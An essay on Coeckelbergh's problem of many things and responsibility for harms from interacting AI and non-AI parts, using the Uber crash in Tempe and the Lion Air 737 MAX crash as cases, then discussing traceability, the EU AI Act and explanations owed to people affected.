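# Coeckelbergh's Problem of Many Things in Responsibility for AI

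## Responsibility, control and the problem of many hands

The problem of many things is the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for a harm when many interacting technologies, only some of them AI, contributed to it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh discussed it alongside the older problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

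### Two conditions for being responsible

Coeckelbergh works from two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle's account of voluntary action in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that a person caused the action and had enough control over it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks that control. The epistemic condition requires that she also knew what she was doing. A nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled vial fails this condition because she controls the injection but does not know what she is giving.

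Aristotle also listed the things a person can be ignorant of: who he is, what he is doing, whom he is acting on, to what end, in what manner, and with what instrument. Coeckelbergh focuses on the instrument, which he thinks philosophers have often overlooked. A judge does not know her instrument well enough if she relies on software to estimate whether someone will reoffend and cannot tell how it arrived at the estimate.

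Modern writers have focused mostly on control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a standard reference, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent has enough control when her action comes from her own way of deliberating and that way responds to reasons. She need not have been able to act otherwise. Their account, like Aristotle's, describes one person and her action. Coeckelbergh remarks that neither Aristotle nor many contemporary analytic philosophers include "with whom" among the conditions, and much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility for AI starts from that omission.

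In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a short reference entry, Kuilman distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which is blameworthiness for something that has happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which is an obligation to prevent something from happening. A person can have one without the other. For example, a safety manager hired after an accident has to prevent the next one but bears no blame for the last. Coeckelbergh mostly asks about backward-looking responsibility, though he thinks the answers should affect how people build AI.

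### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make the control condition harder to meet. In his account, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does if it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it has a flaw. The operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down his house with a normally burning candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

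His argument that learning machines upset this arrangement has three premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own behaviour while in use, so that neither maker nor operator can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
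3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

For some of what these machines do, therefore, no one can fairly be held responsible, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias adds that society will not give the machines up, so the gap will widen.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Matthias supports by ranking programming methods by how much control the programmer keeps. In a conventional program, she writes every line, and anyone can inspect it. A neural network stores its knowledge in many numerical weights, and she can only test how the network behaves. A system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error and may keep learning while in use, so mistakes are part of how it works rather than a defect. One of his examples is an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor and makes him miss a costly meeting.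 The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery.

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point and says that there may have been no safer system to choose. The concession seems larger than he allows, because the manufacturer controlled the decision to sell the elevator even though it could not control what the elevator did that morning.

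Coeckelbergh states as an explicit assumption the third premise, which Matthias leaves unstated. He assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that moral agency requires, so responsibility for what they do stays with the people who develop and use them. This leaves open which of these people are responsible and whether they can always bear that responsibility. Coeckelbergh attributes much of the loss of control to speed. An automated anti-missile system, for example, exists because a human decision would come too late. Philosophers still dispute whether true responsibility gaps occur, but the question of which people are responsible remains even if none do.

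### From public officials to programmers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute in many ways to a government decision, it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. People usually responded by blaming either whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distorted the notion of responsibility. He defended personal responsibility, judged by what each official caused and whether she acted willingly, and held that the number of contributors did not excuse any of them.

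Coeckelbergh distinguishes two versions of the problem of many hands. In one, a single person is responsible but nobody can identify them. In the other, several people are responsible, so none of them deserves all the blame. Better evidence would help identify the person in the first case, but the second also requires a principle for dividing blame, which evidence alone will not supply.

The problem of many hands can lead to a responsibility gap, but the two are different. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that gaps can arise even with very few people. For example, three committee members may each vote consistently, yet the procedure yields a result that none of them wanted.

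Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, according to which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by a faulty action, and described four barriers that keep people from answering for such harms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four barriers and explains what each obscures. Many hands make it hard to tell who caused the harm. Calling errors "bugs" obscures fault, because it lets developers pass them off as unavoidable. Blaming the computer puts a machine in the place of the person who ought to answer. Ownership without liability lets software firms deny responsibility through the terms of service that customers click to accept.

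Nissenbaum's barriers of bugs and blaming the computer both concern the machine, but they only loosely anticipate Coeckelbergh's many things because neither depends on several technologies interacting. She objects that people treat bugs as nobody's fault, which could happen with one faulty line in one program, and that they treat the computer as a moral agent, which they can do with a single machine. Her account of many hands comes closer, since she notes there that computer systems usually consist of segments, or modules. However, she offers this as a reason why computing is so exposed to the problem of many hands, not as a separate barrier.

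*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI worsens the problem of many hands. Developers do not fully specify what a machine-learning system will do, and they increasingly delegate decisions to it. As a result, the many people who contribute to an outcome are less clearly in control of it or informed about it.

### The crash in Tempe

Coeckelbergh's example of many hands is the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Arizona in March 2018. He asks who was responsible and lists the software's developers, the company that built the car, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the State of Arizona as regulator. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport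 accidents. The NTSB adopted the report a few weeks after Coeckelbergh's paper appeared.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

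Coeckelbergh writes that the software seems to have identified the pedestrian as "a false positive", meaning a detection where there was no real obstacle. The NTSB found instead that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle and then variously as an unknown object, a vehicle again and a bicycle. Its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

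Uber's software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman already required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. After that second, the design still ruled out emergency braking because braking could only have softened the collision, not prevented it. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 miles per hour. Concern about false alarms therefore shaped the outcome through a delay that engineers chose, not because the system dismissed the woman as a false alarm.

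The NTSB looked at more parties than the software and the person at the wheel:

| Party | What the investigators found | Place in the finding of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Was streaming a television show on her phone; looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | Probable cause |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Assessed risks poorly; had cut the crew from two operators to one; rarely checked video of its operators | Contributing factor |
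| Pedestrian | Crossed in front of an approaching car, with methamphetamine in her blood | Contributing factor |
| Arizona's Department of Transportation | Had no process for approving tests on safety grounds | Contributing factor |
| Federal road safety regulator | Had set no standards for automated driving; left safety self-assessments voluntary | None, but received recommendations |
| Volvo | Let Uber design the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking switched off in autonomous mode | None |

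The last row is more important than its position suggests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo and Uber considered this system incompatible with Uber's automated driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

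The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and its "probable cause" is a finding about causation. Porter and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility from moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties that come with a role. Under their suggested test, a contributor is a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Several of the contributors in the table can pass this test at once.

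Moral responsibility also requires control and knowledge, and the operator fairly clearly had both. She had trained for the job and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The company's managers were not much less responsible. They decided how many people sat in the car. They also had a camera pointed at the operator and had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in the eleven months to February 2018, so they could hardly claim not to have known the risk.

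In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal case did not divide the blame between her and Uber, whose oversight the NTSB had criticised.

The crash is also a poor example of Matthias's gap. Whatever caused the shifting classifications, they led to a collision because of rules that people had written, which discarded the tracking record, imposed a one-second delay and limited braking. Uber later changed all of these rules. The difficulty was that many people, rather than none, controlled the features that mattered.

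### Spreading responsibility over everyone

One reply to the problem of many hands is to spread responsibility for a joint outcome over everyone who contributed to it, rather than look for a single responsible person. In a 2018 article that Coeckelbergh quotes, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi observe that the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among many actors, and conclude, "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility."

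Coeckelbergh accepts distributed responsibility as a conceptual solution, but objects that it does not tell anyone how to distribute responsibility in practice. Investigators may not know all the contributions or the extent of each, and the contributions may also be unequal. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after exchanges with users led it to post racist and misogynistic comments. One study of the affair mainly blamed the designers, the developers and those who decided to release the bot. Coeckelbergh is not sure why the users should bear so much less of the responsibility. This disagreement helps his point, since people who agree that responsibility is shared can still disagree about how to divide it.

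Contributors who want to avoid blame may also misreport what they did. In the Tempe investigation, the operator told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and the streaming service's records showed a programme playing throughout the trip. These records let investigators correct her account. With only the testimony of the people involved, any division of responsibility would have rested partly on a false statement.

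Taddeo and Floridi's list of actors includes designers, developers, users, software and hardware. If Coeckelbergh is right that machines cannot be responsible, the software and hardware can contribute to a harm but cannot share responsibility for it. Someone must then trace their contributions back to people, which requires first establishing what each part did.

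## How many interacting technologies obscure who is responsible

Coeckelbergh's remarks on many things concern this tracing from parts to people. He gives the subject only a few paragraphs and does not set out a formal argument, but its steps are fairly clear:

1. Only human beings can be responsible.
2. Technical parts, whether or not they are AI, contribute causally to harm.
3. Each part has its own developers, users and maintainers.
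4. Parts also affect one another through their interfaces, so the cause of a harm may lie in a connection between parts.
5. Software, data and hardware have long histories, in which different people took part at different times.
6. It is often unclear where the AI ends and other technology begins, so blaming "the AI" may not single out any particular part or people.
7. Investigators therefore have to establish which parts contributed, how they interacted and when, before they can work out which people are responsible.

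Coeckelbergh assumes that a machine cannot itself be to blame, so investigators who find a faulty sensor still have to ask who made it, repaired it, installed it and relied on it.

Investigators need to trace only the parts that made a difference, so Coeckelbergh's claim that it is important to clarify "all" these relations is too strong if it means they must map everything. The NTSB, for example, could show that the operator in Tempe was watching television without tracing every supplier of the car. But investigators often cannot tell which parts made a difference until they have examined many others. Even a complete map shows them only who might be responsible, because someone who made or repaired a part is responsible only if she also had enough control and knowledge.

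### The history of the phrase

Coeckelbergh calls the problem of many things an "issue" in the abstract and writes only of "many things" in the text, so the full phrase does not appear in his paper. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) used the full phrase in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, a survey study about bail decisions, where they credited him with the idea and compared it to the problem of many hands.

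Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the US and UK*, kept the word "issue" but explained it differently, describing AI itself as a collection of entities and technologies. This description leaves out the parts around the AI, such as the sensor in Coeckelbergh's example.

In the review *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021*, Santoni de Sio (2021) writes that Coeckelbergh repeated the idea in his book's chapter on responsibility, arguing that AI may aggravate the problem of many hands by adding "many (intelligent) things" to it. The word "intelligent" narrows the idea from the paper, where a simple sensor counts as much as software does. Coeckelbergh (2023) later returned to a related point, the ignorance that opaque AI creates in its users.

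### Long histories and unclear boundaries

Time matters because a part's owner and condition can change. If a repair shop damaged a sensor that was sound when it left the factory, the shop is a better candidate for blame than the manufacturer. Time also affects the epistemic condition, because a company may know something about a product a year after the first sale that it didn't know at the start, and it could still warn its customers then.

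Software makes this history especially long. Coeckelbergh points out that engineers may work with code written long ago by people nobody can now trace. Machine learning adds a history of data, which some people provide, knowingly or not, and others collect, process, sell and analyse. People may also use a system for something other than its original purpose. In Coeckelbergh's example, the police use face recognition for surveillance after it was developed for medicine. The original developer has contributed to an outcome she may never have considered.

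Responsibility is also harder to assign when it is unclear what counts as AI. Suppose a self-driving car has a camera, a neural network that recognises pedestrians and a fixed rule for braking. "The AI" could mean the network alone or the whole driving system, and the two have different makers. Coeckelbergh notes that people often use the term for smart algorithms in general. Mühlhoff (2025) goes further and calls it a catch-all label used to sell products and attract funding, often for what people could equally call automation. Coeckelbergh's answer is that, whatever counts as AI, investigators should identify the components, how they interact and how they relate to people.

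### Counting the interfaces

A simple calculation illustrates how quickly possible connections multiply. Each of n parts can connect to n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise interfaces. Six parts have 15, and 20 parts have 190. If each of the 20 parts exists in three versions, every pair has nine possible version combinations, for a total of 1,710.

These numbers are upper limits, because engineers connect most parts to only a few others, and an investigator can ignore pairs that never exchange anything. However, the formula leaves out failures that need three or more parts at once, and these can be the hardest to foresee.

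### Three kinds of failure

Coeckelbergh runs together three kinds of failure that make it difficult to find the responsible people for different reasons.

A **hidden fault** is a defect in one part that investigators struggle to locate. It resembles the version of the problem of many hands in which a single person is responsible but nobody can identify them. With a hidden fault, however, investigators must find the defective part, such as a leaking valve, before they can look for the person responsible by asking who made and inspected it.

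In a **joint failure**, every part meets its specification but the combination causes harm. For example, a hospital monitor may send a reading every ten seconds while an alarm program ignores readings more than five seconds old, each as its maker specified. The alarm then has no usable reading half of the time, although neither product is defective, so there is no faulty part to trace back to a person. Whoever combined the two products is the obvious candidate for responsibility, but it may have been nobody's job to check that they worked together. Joint failures add the most to the problem of many hands, because the relevant people may never have dealt with one another and each can truthfully say that her own part worked.

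A **false input** occurs when a non-AI part gives an AI system wrong data and the system responds to it as designed. For example, a dirty camera lens could cause a well-made driving system to swerve. The main risk here is blaming the wrong people, because witnesses see the car swerve but not the lens. Finding the dirty lens does not clear the system's designers, who may have had good reason to expect dirty lenses and make the system check for them.

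### The crash of Lion Air flight 610

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Coeckelbergh uses the crash as an example, but his paper came out a day before the investigators' final findings, so he could report only a suggestion that a sensor had malfunctioned. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, does not assign blame. Its final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors without ranking them.

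The sensor was a small vane on the left side of the nose. It measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. During the flight, the left sensor gave readings about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only the left reading. It responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this more than 20 times in little over six minutes, and the pilots eventually lost control.

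**The sensor** was older than the aircraft and had flown on another airline's plane until August 2017, when mechanics removed it because of faulty speed and altitude displays. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, replaced its worn vane and recalibrated it. The shop used a different test instrument from the one in the manufacturer's manual and had no written instructions for it. If one switch was in the wrong position, a technician could introduce a large error that the final test would not reveal. The local office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had accepted the instrument without noticing that the instructions were missing. After the repair, the sensor stayed in storage until October 28, 2018, when an engineer in Denpasar installed it on the Lion Air plane to replace a faulty one.

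KNKT concluded that Xtra had miscalibrated the sensor, but it had to infer this because nobody recovered the sensor from the sea. *Boeing 737 MAX*, a critique on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that investigators showed only that such an error was possible, and that it could not explain the aircraft's technical problems in the weeks before. The flight recorder data support KNKT's main conclusion, since the 21-degree difference appeared on the first flight after the sensor was replaced. KNKT also found an intermittent break in the original sensor's wiring, which accounts for at least some of the earlier problems. How the error got into the replacement sensor is less certain. The FAA nevertheless revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the findings came out, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

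Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing also wanted the aircraft to feel enough like older 737s that pilots would not need simulator training. Its analysts assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unintended activation within three seconds, so they rated the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". With that rating, the rules did not require MCAS to use a second sensor. Boeing later raised the largest movement that MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not simulate an unintended activation at the higher limit or update all of its safety documents.

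Two interactions with the cockpit controls made MCAS more dangerous. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had disabled this protection for MCAS. Pilots could also counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but doing so reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.

**The missing warning** was a message telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing intended it as a standard feature, but a subcontractor's software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. It is easier to say who was responsible for this decision than for the original mistake, because by then Boeing knew about the problem and could have told the airlines.

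Maintenance staff had two chances to find the faulty reading. The engineer in Denpasar lacked the recommended test equipment and used an approved alternative test. He did not record the results, and the photographs he later gave investigators showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB tried the alternative test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, it detected the error. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had performed it properly.

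The next crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening and also encountered MCAS. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, which was to cut power to the stabiliser motor. In the log they reported disagreeing speed and altitude displays and a warning light, but not the continuous stall warning or that they had cut the power. An engineer in Jakarta ran checks for the reported problems, and the aircraft passed, but the checks did not test the sensor's values. KNKT thought that if the missing warning had appeared, the crew would most likely have reported it and led the engineer to the right test.

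The pilots of the final flight had never learned about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals with the FAA's agreement. The captain repeatedly countered its nose-down movements but then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer did not correct enough. He had also struggled to find the right checklist, and both weaknesses had appeared in his training records. The pilots made mistakes, but they clearly did not meet one part of the epistemic condition for responsibility, because they did not know their instrument. Coeckelbergh makes this point about 737 MAX pilots, though he wrongly attributes the nose-down movements to an "advanced autopilot system", when MCAS worked only with the autopilot off.

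The crash combined all three kinds of failure. The faulty calibration was a hidden fault that the repair shop and two engineers missed. It gave MCAS a false input, but that does not excuse Boeing's designers. Boeing had records of 25 stall-warning activations on 737s over 17 years, mostly caused by failures of these sensors, and KNKT concluded that the company should have foreseen the danger.

The crash was also partly a joint failure. MCAS followed its specification, and KNKT found that its reliance on one sensor met all certification requirements. The failure was only partly joint because the sensor was defective and Boeing had not submitted all the required documents. But replacing the sensor would still have left MCAS dependent on a single sensor. In its statement on the findings, Boeing announced that MCAS would in future activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response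 to a false reading. The main thing that needed fixing was the link between the sensors and the software, which Boeing controlled.

### What follows from the absence of machine learning

MCAS was conventional automation, not machine learning. In *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the FAA describes it as part of the speed trim system, which improves the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. KNKT calls that system a flight control law, a rule for turning measurements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers wrote the rule, and it did not change with experience.

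The crash, Coeckelbergh's main example, therefore supports a claim about complex technology in general rather than about AI in particular. He can accept this, since he says that much of his argument also applies to other automation. The crash does not support Matthias's responsibility gap either, because people had chosen the features of MCAS that mattered and could have predicted what it would do with a false reading. Investigators also did not have to decide whether MCAS counted as AI, because the answer would not have changed who calibrated the sensor or who chose to rely on that sensor alone.

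Machine learning would probably have made the investigation harder. KNKT could see from the rule that a high reading would trigger it. With a neural network, investigators might have to rerun the same version on the recorded data, then correct the false reading and see whether the output changed.

Machine learning can make it harder to tell a hidden fault in one part from a joint failure, in which each part meets its specification but the combination fails. Telling them apart requires a specification for each part, and developers do not fully specify what a machine-learning system will do. If a network that recognises 99 percent of pedestrians misses one in unusual clothing, it may be unclear whether the network is defective or is working as well as its developer promised. In an AI supply chain, where firms build on one another's models and data, the same doubt can arise about several parts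 at once.

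## Tracing the parts and answering to the people affected

Much of the evidence of what each part did disappears unless someone keeps it. Coeckelbergh therefore recommends traceability, which means keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what each part did and when, and who made or maintained it. He also argues that people who use AI should be answerable, meaning that they owe reasons for their conduct to the people it affects. Neither remedy is specific to the problem of many things, which raises the question of how well each works when several parts together cause a harm.

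### What the records must contain

Coeckelbergh says little about traceability except that, without a record, people will struggle to attribute responsibility. He does not say what the record should contain, but his argument about many things implies a fairly long list:

- which parts the system contained and which version of each was running
- what each part sent to the others, and when
- who made, changed, installed and maintained each part
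- what these people knew about its weaknesses, and whom they warned

Knowledge belongs on the list because a record of causes alone cannot show that anyone met the epistemic condition. A supplier that warned its customers about a fault is in a different position from one that hid it, even if the fault did the same damage.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) discusses two of the more detailed proposals that later writers have made. Joshua Kroll recommends structured logs and a design process that outsiders can inspect and reproduce. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues would keep records from the decision to commission the system through data collection, training and testing.

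Such records help most with hidden faults and false inputs, as repair records and flight data did in the Lion Air investigation. Joint failures are harder to trace because each firm's log may look normal, so investigators need to see what passed between the parts. Records also can't replace having someone check the parts together in advance.

Firms also have a reason not to keep good records. As Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that regulators can use against it, and a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A firm that never made a record does not need to misreport what it did, so traceability probably has to be a legal duty.

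### Why AI agents are hard to trace

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, often by using other software. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, including choosing the stock, setting the prices and managing the inventory. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. To explain one bad sale, an investigator would need the employees' messages and the cost information available to Claude, as well as the model.

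This was a simple case, with one company running its own model. A commercial agent may combine one firm's model with a second firm's software, several other firms' tools and the customer's data. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the business using such a system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. Better disclosure would not be enough in this last case, a joint failure, because no single supplier had anything to disclose.

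Tracing also faces technical obstacles. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that firms increasingly use one AI system's output as input or training data for another. They describe this process as non-injective, which means different inputs can lead to the same output, so someone who sees only the output cannot always tell which input produced it. Logging the inputs solves this for a single decision but helps much less with training data, because training blends a huge number of examples into one set of numerical weights.

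Rerunning an agent may not show what happened either. Reed and colleagues describe generative AI's exact responses as irreproducible, and warn that a language model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible without being true. A website or database the agent consulted may also have changed since. Investigators therefore need a record made during the original run, including what each tool returned.

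### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role. Model providers supply general-purpose models, and system providers build applications, often using those models. Deployers, such as a bank that buys a loan-assessment system, use the applications. According to Reed and colleagues, deployers' duties under the Act include monitoring the system, keeping logs and suspending use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Most of the Act's obligations cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed those obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

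Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division suits agents poorly. A model provider understands its model but cannot foresee every set of tools that customers will connect to it. A deployer knows the setting but depends on what firms further up the chain tell it. A 2026 amendment partly addresses the problem. A firm that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider does not have to share these if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

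For the problem of many things, the most important gap in the Act concerns the firms that make the tools an agent uses. These firms are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act mostly leaves their cooperation to contracts with the high-risk system's provider. It has hardly any roles for firms that make the non-AI parts, and Coeckelbergh's sensor example suggests that this is a mistake.

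### A map of the organisations

Researchers have begun to map who supplies whom in AI. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 major model providers and ran Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They collected over 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them.

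The result covers about 9,700 organisations and other actors. After the researchers removed rarely mentioned actors and unclear relationships, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained. The best-connected tenth of companies had about 80 percent of the ties between companies. These figures count reported relationships, not money or market share, and the choice of starting firms favours large model providers. If the pattern is real, though, record-keeping duties on a few hundred companies would reach a large part of the industry.

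The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, could not check four because the sources were unavailable, and found one already established relationship that the model had labelled as proposed. So the extraction seems fairly accurate, but it cannot include private deals, and about 80 percent of the relationships appear in only one document.

The map's main limitation for the problem of many things is that it shows organisations rather than parts. An investigator could learn from it that a bank's supplier uses OpenAI's models, but not which version was running on the day of a decision or what data another firm's tool had passed to the model. It is therefore more useful for the problem of many hands, where it can help investigators decide whom to question.

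### Why people owe an explanation

Even if the records are complete and investigators know exactly what happened, the person harmed may still know nothing. Coeckelbergh's second remedy starts from that person's position. He argues that responsibility is a relation between an agent, who acts, and a responsibility patient, whom the action affects, so the agent is responsible *to* someone as well as *for* something.

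This gives Coeckelbergh two justifications for explainability. A judge who relies on a risk score that she cannot explain does not meet the epistemic condition. She also wrongs the defendant, who can reasonably ask why she is sending him to prison. The relational justification adds to the usual epistemic one, because a judge who understood the score perfectly but refused to explain it would meet the epistemic condition and still wrong the defendant.

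Coeckelbergh then argues that a human being has to give the explanation, since he assumes that only humans can really give reasons. Technical explainability, meaning whatever a system can reveal about how it works, is only a means to this end. It has to be good enough for one person to explain a decision to another.

Research on explanation suggests that people do not usually offer or expect a complete chain of causes. They select what the other person needs to know, and Coeckelbergh thinks we should not demand more of AI's users than of anyone else. This makes it easier for users to answer to the people affected, but they must also be willing and able to work out what those people want to know, and he recommends asking them. Where decisions come too fast for anyone to answer in time, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

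### A refused loan

One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommended refusing someone credit. The explanation would be even harder to give if the recommendation resulted from how two suppliers' products interact.

Suppose a woman who earns €3,400 a month applies for a loan. The bank checks her income with one supplier's service, which searches payroll databases and leaves the income field blank if it finds nothing. The bank then uses another supplier's scoring model, which treats a blank field as zero. Her employer is too small to appear in the databases, so the model scores her as if she earned nothing and the bank refuses the loan, even though both products worked as their makers specified.

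Technical explainability could mislead the bank here. Many explanation tools list the inputs that most affected a model's output, and in this case the list would begin with low income. That would correctly describe the model's calculation, but the woman's income is not low. The tool explains only one part of the system, so it would not show the error in the connection between two parts.

The bank owes her the answer, since it chose the two products, connected them and refused the loan. Coeckelbergh says that developers and users both owe answers to the people affected, so the suppliers would owe her one too. But the suppliers have never dealt with her and may not know of each other's products, so in practice the bank would have to question them and put the answer together.

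It is less clear that the employee she talks to can do this. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI in their jobs, including five in banking. The bankers' systems approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to explain the results to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the workers remained accountable for decisions they no longer made. The interviews show that a bank can put an employee in charge of explaining decisions without giving that employee the means to explain them, though five bankers are too few to show how common this is.

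That inability does not excuse the institution. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model was at fault. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that uses a system's output takes on responsibility for it.

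If the bank logged that the income field was blank, the loan officer can give a short, adequate answer: the bank found no record of the woman's income and wrongly counted it as zero. Without the log, the officer can only repeat that the income was too low. So the bank needs traceability to be answerable.

The conversation can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in the logs. The woman knows her salary, so she will recognise the mistake as soon as she hears the stated reason. An engineer looking at the same record would see two products working normally. Coeckelbergh does not mention this advantage, but it makes his remedy more useful for joint failures than it first appears.

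The case also exposes a weakness in Coeckelbergh's account, which asks whether explanations can count as reasons but then treats the two much alike. The blank field explains why the bank refused the loan, but it was nobody's reason for refusing it and does not justify the refusal. If the bank is honest, it will tell the woman that it had no good reason, and she will then want it to do something. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. An explanation does none of these by itself. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) similarly argues that explanations in public benefits should support review and appeal rather than be an end in themselves.

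### Do people expect AI to justify its decisions?

Lima and colleagues provided early evidence on this in a 2021 study of bail decisions. They ran two online experiments with American participants, 200 in one and 194 in the other after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each participant read eight short cases based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida. Half of the cases involved an AI program and half a human judge. In one experiment, the program or human advised the judge making the decision, and in the other, the program or human made the decision.

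Participants rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3. For both humans and AI, they agreed most strongly with the answerability statement, that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision. They expected slightly less justification from AI advisers than from human ones, a difference of 0.167 points, but their expectations of AI and human decision-makers did not differ significantly. They blamed AI and humans to a similar degree, although they thought that humans had more authority and a greater obligation to oversee the task.

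These results support Coeckelbergh's claim that people want reasons. They neither support nor refute his claim that the reasons should come from humans, because participants judged whether the program should justify itself, and nobody asked them whether they would rather hear from the court or the developer. The samples were also younger, more educated and more liberal than the American population. The study came out before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that could produce a fluent justification.

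### Could explanations shift the blame?

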